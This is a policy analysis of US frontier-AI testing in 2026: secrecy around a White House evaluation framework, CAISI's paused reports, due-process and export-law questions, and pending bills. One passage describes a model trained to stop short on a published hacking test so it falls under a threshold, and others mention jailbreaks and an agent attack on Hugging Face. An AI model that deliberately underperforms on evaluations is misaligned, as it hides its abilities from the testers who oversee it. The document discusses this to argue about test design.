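| The developer | Why officials object to its model, and on what evidence | Correct an error, fix the model or appeal |
| Congress | What officials did, and under which law | Change the law, cut funding or hold hearings |
| The courts | The legal authority and the facts behind an order | Cancel the order |
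| The public | The rules and the testers' overall record | Vote, criticise, or choose another product |

Explaining a decision to one audience does not satisfy the others. In August 2026 the White House explained its testing framework to several large AI companies and to hardly anyone else. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the framework, argues that undisclosed rules prevent every other check from working. Courts, for example, "cannot review action they cannot identify."

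### What the government has published

Executive Order 14409 classifies the process for measuring a model's hacking ability, and the threshold for covered models is also secret. The order does not classify the voluntary framework itself, as Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) points out. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web. The order does not require publication, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes.

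*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller companies attended the next day's industry briefing. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. Either way, a developer without an invitation cannot read the terms it would be volunteering for. *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that people in the industry worry such developers won't take part for that reason, which would defeat the framework's purpose. Officials also told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

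The criteria for trusted partners are also unclear. The status is valuable because partners can repair their own systems before other organisations can. In June, the Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of partners whose names and qualifications it has not published. A bank that officials left out would not know why, or how to qualify. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government might be eligible.

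Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September. It wants the text, the terms of participation, the legal basis, the names of participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified tests. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of a few people in the discussion. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

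The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified information, trade secrets and some internal deliberations. These exemptions might cover a company's comments or an early draft, but they apply less clearly to a finished, unclassified framework. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption for deliberations does not let agencies keep "secret law", meaning undisclosed rules that they have adopted. The administration could reply that a voluntary framework isn't law because it binds nobody, but that argument is weaker if companies don't feel free to ignore the framework.

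In October President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February 2027, and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But there is no sign that it has published the framework or the criteria for trusted partners.

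### CAISI's missing reports

On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, an article for The Wall Street Journal, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, reportedly gave the instruction out of concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its findings within the government.

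NIST's list of publications includes CAISI's assessments of three Chinese models released since June (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), but no American model in that period. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* is therefore too broad when it says that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The last American model on the list seems to be one that CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested jointly with the British institute in 2024. So the public was learning very little about CAISI's tests of American models even before the June instruction.

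This pattern makes CAISI's work hard to judge. Readers can see its findings on DeepSeek, but they cannot compare them with its findings on OpenAI or check whether it holds both to the same standard. CAISI does still publish on methods, and its draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties have asked the government to disclose more. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that publication helps other researchers and makes businesses aware of unsafe Chinese models.

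On 3 August, five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) sent nine groups of questions to the White House and three departments. They accepted that the government may have been responding to real dangers in June, but they asked about its standards and legal authority, and how an affected company could see the case against it, submit technical evidence and appeal. They also asked how officials record their informal requests for changes to a model. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued mainly that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may choose a Chinese one.

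Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August about CAISI's leadership. Collin Burns had lost the director's job after four days in April, and Chris Fall had left it in July after three months. Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan required this where appropriate. There is a good case for keeping a safety tester away from political content. But nobody has explained the change, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI stopped running those tests or only stopped publishing the results.

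None of these letters appears to have received a public answer. The closest to one was Jeffrey Kessler's testimony to a House committee in July about the Anthropic order. Individual members cannot compel a reply. A committee majority can issue a subpoena, and Congress can make an agency's funding depend on regular reports, but agencies can easily ignore letters from the minority party.

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials at CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could soon move the real decisions to people whom Congress and the public find harder to question. Heads of Commerce Department units regularly testify to Congress, but presidents of both parties have resisted letting their own advisers do so. Some White House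 offices that only advise the president are also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

### The case for secrecy

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, but there are good arguments for keeping parts of the system secret.

A published test is easier to cheat on. Suppose officials apply their rules to any model that completes 25 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a network. A developer that knew this could train its model to stop after step 24 on the simulated network, even though the model could go further on a real one. Even an honest developer might accidentally train its model on published exercises, and the model's score would then reflect memory as well as skill.

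Publishing thresholds and results can also help attackers. If the government announces that it treats a model as dangerous once it can take over a certain kind of industrial controller, a foreign intelligence service learns that those controllers are poorly defended. A detailed public report on a jailbreak would spread the method before the developer had fixed the flaw.

Developers also have secrets to protect. They may give testers an unreleased model without its safeguards, along with details of how those safeguards work. Axios expected the framework to include rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure for this reason. In a voluntary system, a developer that fears a leak can decline to submit its model, so testers need to offer some confidentiality to get models to test.

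There are strong reasons to protect test questions, unpatched flaws and trade secrets, but they do little to justify hiding how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a developer can challenge it. For example, knowing that a company may ask for a second test does not help a criminal.

### What officials could publish safely

| Information | Reason to withhold it | What officials could still publish |
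|---|---|---|
| Test exercises | Developers could train on them | The abilities tested, and old exercises no longer in use |
| Exact threshold | It may expose weak defences or help developers stay just below it | A description in words, with each developer told its own result |
| Results for one model | They may lead attackers to unpatched flaws | A summary once the developer has fixed the flaws |
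| Names of trusted partners | Thieves might target them to steal access | The criteria, and the number of partners in each industry |
| Procedure, deadlines and appeals | Hardly any | The full text |

The British institute has already published Mythos Preview's success rates and explained the limits of its tests without revealing the exercises. In April, Anthropic also named eleven of its early partners, so it evidently thought the risk to them was tolerable.

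Critics of the framework mostly accept a compromise of this kind. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the free-market R Street Institute to Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework's standards, structure and procedures, but accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A company that runs part of the electricity grid could then show that it qualifies, whatever its relations with the White House.

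Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* compares AI testing to bank regulation. The comparison is useful because bank regulation distinguishes secrecy about results from secrecy about rules. American supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly to avoid causing a run, but the rules on how much capital a bank must hold are public.

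Congress could see the classified parts, since its members may read classified material by virtue of their office and staff with security clearances can help them. Presidents must report even covert operations to the intelligence committees or, in extraordinary cases, to a few congressional leaders. The rules for testing commercial software seem no more sensitive than covert operations.

But private briefings cannot replace publication. From 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but they could not say what it was. The public learned only in 2013, through Edward Snowden's leaks, that the government was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the act had not authorised the collection. Some legislators had known about it for years but could not use what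 they knew to persuade voters. The people affected could not easily sue over a programme they didn't know about.

### What due process requires

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property "without due process of law". It also protects companies. Due process normally requires the government to say what it intends to do, give its reasons, and allow a response before an impartial decision-maker. How much of this the government must provide, and when, depends on the case.

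In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had stopped a man's disability benefits after reviewing his medical reports. They had told him why and let him reply in writing, and he could have a full hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court held that this was enough. It weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a better procedure would help;
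- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

For a frontier model, the first factor favours the developer, which may lose its main product for weeks. The second depends on the dispute. In June the parties disagreed about whether a jailbreak gave attackers anything that other public models did not. Engineers could have tested that in a day or two, so a chance to reply would have been very useful. The third factor favours the government in a real emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let a city seize food it considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Officials who honestly believe that a model is giving criminals a working weapon should also be able to act before a hearing.

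In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that even in a national security case, a company was entitled to notice, to the unclassified evidence behind the decision, and to a chance to rebut it. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. After a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The company never saw the evidence. A statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the court held that it did not bar a complaint about the procedure.

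The ruling gave Ralls no right to the classified evidence and did not question the president's judgement about security, and the company eventually sold the projects. But the ruling is a good precedent for a developer, because the court rejected the idea that officials can cite national security to avoid giving any reasons.

Anthropic would have faced one obstacle that Ralls did not. Ralls owned the wind farm companies under state law, whereas courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The government could argue that it took away only an opportunity to export. Anthropic could answer that the order also cut off its American customers, because the company had no quick way to tell them apart from foreigners.

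Those customers have a weaker claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's certification, which forced its residents to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no due process right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the Anthropic order, would have had to overcome this precedent to win on due process. Its chief executive has since supported Protect Democracy's lawsuit with a sworn statement, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026).

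### Export orders in court

Most companies that challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act generally requires agencies to seek public comment before they issue a rule, and it lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts export controls from nearly all of the Act. A developer challenging an export control therefore cannot use the ordinary argument that the Commerce Department ignored the evidence.

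Two kinds of claim remain. One is that the order violates the Constitution, for example by denying due process or punishing a company for its speech. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court, and section 4821 does not mention them. The other is that officials went beyond their legal powers altogether. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the appeals court in Washington heard such a claim from a man whom the Commerce Department had penalised under an earlier export statute, and ruled in his favour.

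The second kind of claim is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that it succeeds only when an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. Commerce probably lacked authority over all foreign use of a hosted model, but under that test a judge could think that the government had misread "export" and still let the order stand.

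A company has two other routes. The first is an appeal to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which the export regulations allow. But Lutnick had signed the June letter himself, so the under secretary would have had to overrule his own boss. The second is a formal hearing, which a company is entitled to before it pays a civil penalty. But the company would have to disobey the order first to get that hearing, and a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

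### The June interventions, requirement by requirement

The table applies these requirements to the order against Anthropic and to the request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

| Requirement | Order against Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in advance | Barely met: reportedly 90 minutes | Met: talks began before the launch |
| A published standard | Not met | Not met |
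| Written reasons | Not met: the letter cited laws but gave no facts | None published |
| Access to unclassified evidence | Unclear | Unclear |
| A chance to reply | Met only after the order took effect | Met informally |
| An impartial decision-maker | Not met | Not met |
| Review by a court | Available, but very limited | Little to review without an order |
| An explanation to Congress | Partly met, by testimony in July | No public explanation |

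Some of these failures were probably lawful. If officials sincerely believed what David Sacks later said about the jailbreak, they could act on 12 June without a hearing. That excuse weakened as the controls continued, because 18 days was ample time to give Anthropic the unclassified part of the case in writing. If the company had a protected property interest and never received that evidence, the government probably violated the rule in *Ralls*. Anthropic did learn enough to describe the jailbreak publicly, so it may have received the substance informally. A court would need to know what officials told Anthropic and when.

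OpenAI had more opportunity to argue its case, and it got a better result. But a negotiation leaves outsiders less to examine. Neither side has disclosed what OpenAI changed in GPT-5.6 after talking to officials. If officials asked for the changes only in conversation, there may be no document for a court to review, a committee to subpoena or a citizen to request.

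## Statutes proposed to supply a mandate

Congress could require officials to put such requests in writing and defend them before a judge. Its members have proposed several bills that would do some of this, but none had passed by early December 2026. A law that gives a tester a full mandate must specify which models and dangers it covers, what triggers a review, what evidence the decision must rest on, what happens if the deadline passes, what officials may do, how a developer can get reasons for a decision and appeal it, who pays, and when the law expires. Officials will decide whatever Congress leaves open, as they did in the unpublished framework of August.

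### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most detailed public text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft they published in June.

| Question | The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July |
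|---|---|
| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning |
| Which dangers? | A single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, through weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control |
| What triggers a review? | Mainly the calendar, with a report at least every six months |
| What evidence decides it? | A private verifier's judgement of whether the company reduces risks enough for the benefits to outweigh them |
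| What if time runs out? | Releases do not wait for a review, and emergency orders lapse |
| What may officials do? | Suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| What reasons and appeal? | Written reasons, a hearing, and court review of final orders |
| Who pays? | Developers hire the verifiers and pay a registration fee |
| When does it expire? | It has no expiry date |

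The duties depend on a developer's size. Every developer of a covered model must publish a report on it before or at release. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts about five companies in this last group.

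The verifier examines a company's safety practices, but the bill does not require a test before release or give any government body the right to test a model itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer, which has a strong incentive to release it. This objection is mostly right. A verifier can tell the Commerce Department that a company's precautions are inadequate, and the company must reply within 14 days, but officials would normally need an emergency order to stop a launch.

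King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the use of verifiers because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress can't just pay CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." That claim is too strong for hacking, where CAISI and AISI already have working tests, but it is fairer for the broader task of judging whether a company's safety practices are good enough.

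The bill has two weaknesses that its sponsors could easily fix. The first is that the official in charge may raise the compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them, when it should be the reverse. As training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models will fall below 10^26 operations, where neither verifiers nor emergency orders apply. The second is the lack of funding. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the June draft included $100 million a year for CAISI. The July bill does not mention CAISI or authorise any spending on testers.

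### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model in four steps:

1. The Secretary provisionally decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and serves an order, which takes effect at once. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, show the developer the information behind the order, and bear the burden of proof.
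3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and is renewable on a fresh finding.
4. The developer may challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The Secretary must also notify Congress within three days of each order and publish final orders, with redactions if necessary.

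Under these rules, Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the restrictions. But Anthropic might still never have had a judge review the order. Apart from some constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, and the June controls lasted only 18 days. Its fastest remedy would have been to ask Lutnick to withdraw his own order, since he would have had to answer within 14 days. A short right of appeal to a judge during the provisional period would fix this.

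It is also doubtful that the Fable 5 jailbreak would have met the standard. The bill counts a model's help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which would help Anthropic's case that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. However, a separate exception for public information applies only to sources "other than a foundation model", so the government could reply that a rival's model does not count.

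The bill would make these orders the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a release, so it might cover even the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. A developer could sue to stop such an action. But officials could avoid the rule by citing a different danger, such as the risk from foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited. A request already has no legal force, so declaring it unenforceable helps only a developer willing to sue.

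### The bills of autumn 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals under consideration on 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the July bill and two less developed proposals.

| Proposal | How it would control risk | Power to stop a model | Status in early December |
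|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private verifiers assess the largest developers | Emergency orders | Introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards | The government may block dangerous models | Trahan published a summary on 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
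| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and federal safety standards | The Secretary of Commerce may block a release | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Officials respond to models they consider risky | The government may shut down or restrict them | Sponsors unveiled it in the House in July |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care for developers | The government may block unsafe models | Reported in September |

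Trahan's revised bill has lost its Republican partner for now, as Obernolte is still in talks with her but has not formally joined it. In her announcement of the bill's summary, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised that the full text would follow.

The MONITOR Act is the only one of these proposals that clearly creates an approval regime. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, it would at least make the system more legitimate, because Congress would have chosen it openly. But it would face the most serious free speech objections, and its effects would depend heavily on what happens when a verifier is slow.

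The SAFE AI Act is the most far-reaching of these proposals. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced its outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which addresses the main weakness of testing at release. Developers would have to meet federal safety standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

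CAISI could also require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, and to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. That is much more power than a tester needs, and the statute would have to say when CAISI may use it. A separate, narrower bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would require federal pre-release evaluations to check whether a model can do AI research by itself, and would let evaluators ask companies how much of their development work no human reviews.

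Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If AI hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about fourteenfold in that time. Congress could shorten the delay by starting with the hacking tests that already exist and adding the harder standards later.

The House kill switch bill followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. A power to shut models down is useful in an emergency, but somebody has to find the danger first, so it works best alongside a testing programme. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft would instead combine a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions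 against harm, with a power to block unsafe models.

In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing party leaders for a vote on their own proposal (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy planned a Senate kill switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence outright (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). No vote was scheduled on any of these proposals. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

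### Three designs from outside Congress

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint on OpenAI's website that appears to be the company's own work, would require CAISI to evaluate new frontier models and developers to cooperate, but it would not let CAISI veto a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, much as drug companies could under the 1938 act. The main sanction would come later, when a developer whose model caused severe harm could face liability even if it had followed the rules.

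The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the evaluation requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The blueprint also relies on a network of private assessors that would have to start from scratch. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. It thinks liability is the hardest part, but the blueprint states it as a single principle, without a standard that courts could apply.

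Martijn Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent agency that would have 30 days for an ordinary review. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to assess how serious a reported danger is.

The Center for American Progress starts with the power to intervene rather than with testing. It proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review. This would have given the June order against Anthropic a firmer legal basis and made the reasons for it much harder to keep secret.

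### A warning two days before launch

Suppose CAISI has finished testing a hosted model that its developer plans to release at noon on Thursday. At noon on Tuesday, a rival company shows officials a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards and makes it write working attack code.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could try the prompt and tell the developer what it found, but the developer could still launch on Thursday. The developer would have good reason to hesitate, because victims of an attack could later show that the company had known about the flaw. That reason is weaker for a start-up that could never pay for the damage from a major attack.

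Rasser's agency would have until noon on Friday, 24 hours after the launch, to finish its triage. A statute based on this plan would therefore have to specify whether the developer must delay the launch until the triage is finished. Three days should be enough to find out whether the prompt works on the final version, whether it gives attackers anything they can't get from public models, and whether the developer can block it.

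The power that the Center for American Progress proposes would let officials stop the launch on Tuesday afternoon and establish the facts afterwards. This protects the public best if the report is true, but it also lets a false alarm do the most harm. A rival could use a weak report to delay a competitor, and a court might take weeks to lift the restriction. The July FRONTIER Act would also let officials act on Tuesday, but only after provisionally deciding that a catastrophe was imminent, which they could hardly know after seeing one prompt.

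The best response to this case is probably a short automatic pause. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost $300 million and the attacks cost $200 billion, so a three-day pause would cost about $30 million. If that pause let the developer fix the flaw and prevent half of the damage, it would be worthwhile when the probability of the attacks is above 0.03% ($30 million divided by $100 billion). With a threshold that low, officials could reasonably act on a credible report, without proof.

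After 72 hours, the government should have to let the launch go ahead or persuade a judge to extend the pause. This would combine Rasser's time limit with the court review that the Center for American Progress wants. To discourage false alarms, the law could require a method that government testers can reproduce, and allow a second pause only for a different flaw. The law should make it easier to extend the pause for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

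### What California and New York require

State laws already impose some duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. Large developers must send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

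New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed its own frontier law.

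None of these duties requires a developer to submit a model for government testing or wait for permission to release it. The California and New York laws mostly regulate what companies must disclose, so they are useful to a federal tester but cannot replace one. Their usefulness also depends on how officials apply them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for SB 53.

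### Should federal law override them?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. Supporters argue that developers need one set of rules for a product they sell nationwide. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's office argued in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the June draft would extend the leading states' standards to the whole country. A national law could also impose heavier penalties. State maximums are $1 million to $3 million, while the draft would allow up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

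The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the state laws on frontier models are very similar. CSIS finds an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks, so a company can probably satisfy several states with one framework. Different reporting deadlines are a nuisance, but a developer can meet all of them by following the shortest.

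Opponents worry that Congress will remove state rules before federal replacements are in place. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether "new" covers SB 53. If it does, California's requirement to publish a framework would have ended when the act became law, and the equivalent federal requirement could have begun a year later. Americans for Responsible Innovation added that the market for verifiers would take years to develop, and that the preemption had no end date.

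Some conservatives object to preemption on principle. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called the June draft's preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock supports a federal statute and considers the June draft the best framework yet proposed, but thinks its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good.

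Congress has gradually become less willing to override the states, at least in its most prominent bills:

| Proposal | What happens to state laws |
|---|---|
| Republican proposal, November 2025 | States could not enforce their AI laws |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Congress overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Congress permanently overrides certain frontier rules |
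| Senate draft, September 2026 | Congress overrides state AI laws |
| Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, late 2026 | Stronger state laws remain in force |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes the first of these attempts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* is the source for the three-year limit in the June draft. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption from the latest three bills a remarkable shift.

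Congress could let each state duty continue until an equivalent federal duty is in force, rather than override all of them or none. Testing suits a single national system better than reporting does. If many states demanded access to an unreleased model, each demand would add delay and another opportunity to steal the model. States also lack the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers. Since California and New York do not demand such access now, they would lose little if Congress reserved this kind of testing for the federal government.

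### The case against any statute

Some people would prefer that Congress not legislate on testing. The Cato Institute argued in its analysis of the June draft that CAISI, with its current structure and responsibilities, could become the basis for voluntary cooperation between the government and the industry. A law requiring testing might damage that cooperation, since companies tend to share less with a regulator that can punish them. A statute written now might also set rules that the technology soon makes obsolete.

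The administration can also move faster than Congress. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would have allowed at least a year before its verifiers had to start work. But the task force can drop its deadline as easily as it set it, and no law specifies what happens to a developer that misses it. Congress can guard against obsolete rules by giving them an expiry date and letting the agency raise or lower technical thresholds.

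Other critics want a statute but would rather have none than a weak one. In October Politico published details of a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

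Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after similar complaints from other safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

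The threshold is high, and a model that helped criminals shut down one hospital for a week might not reach it. But the July FRONTIER Act used the same two numbers, though it covered more kinds of weapon. The government may never have had part of the power that Hashim fears losing, since export law probably doesn't cover most use of a hosted model. If a judge would strike down a broad power, officials could stop more dangerous releases with a narrow one that courts uphold.
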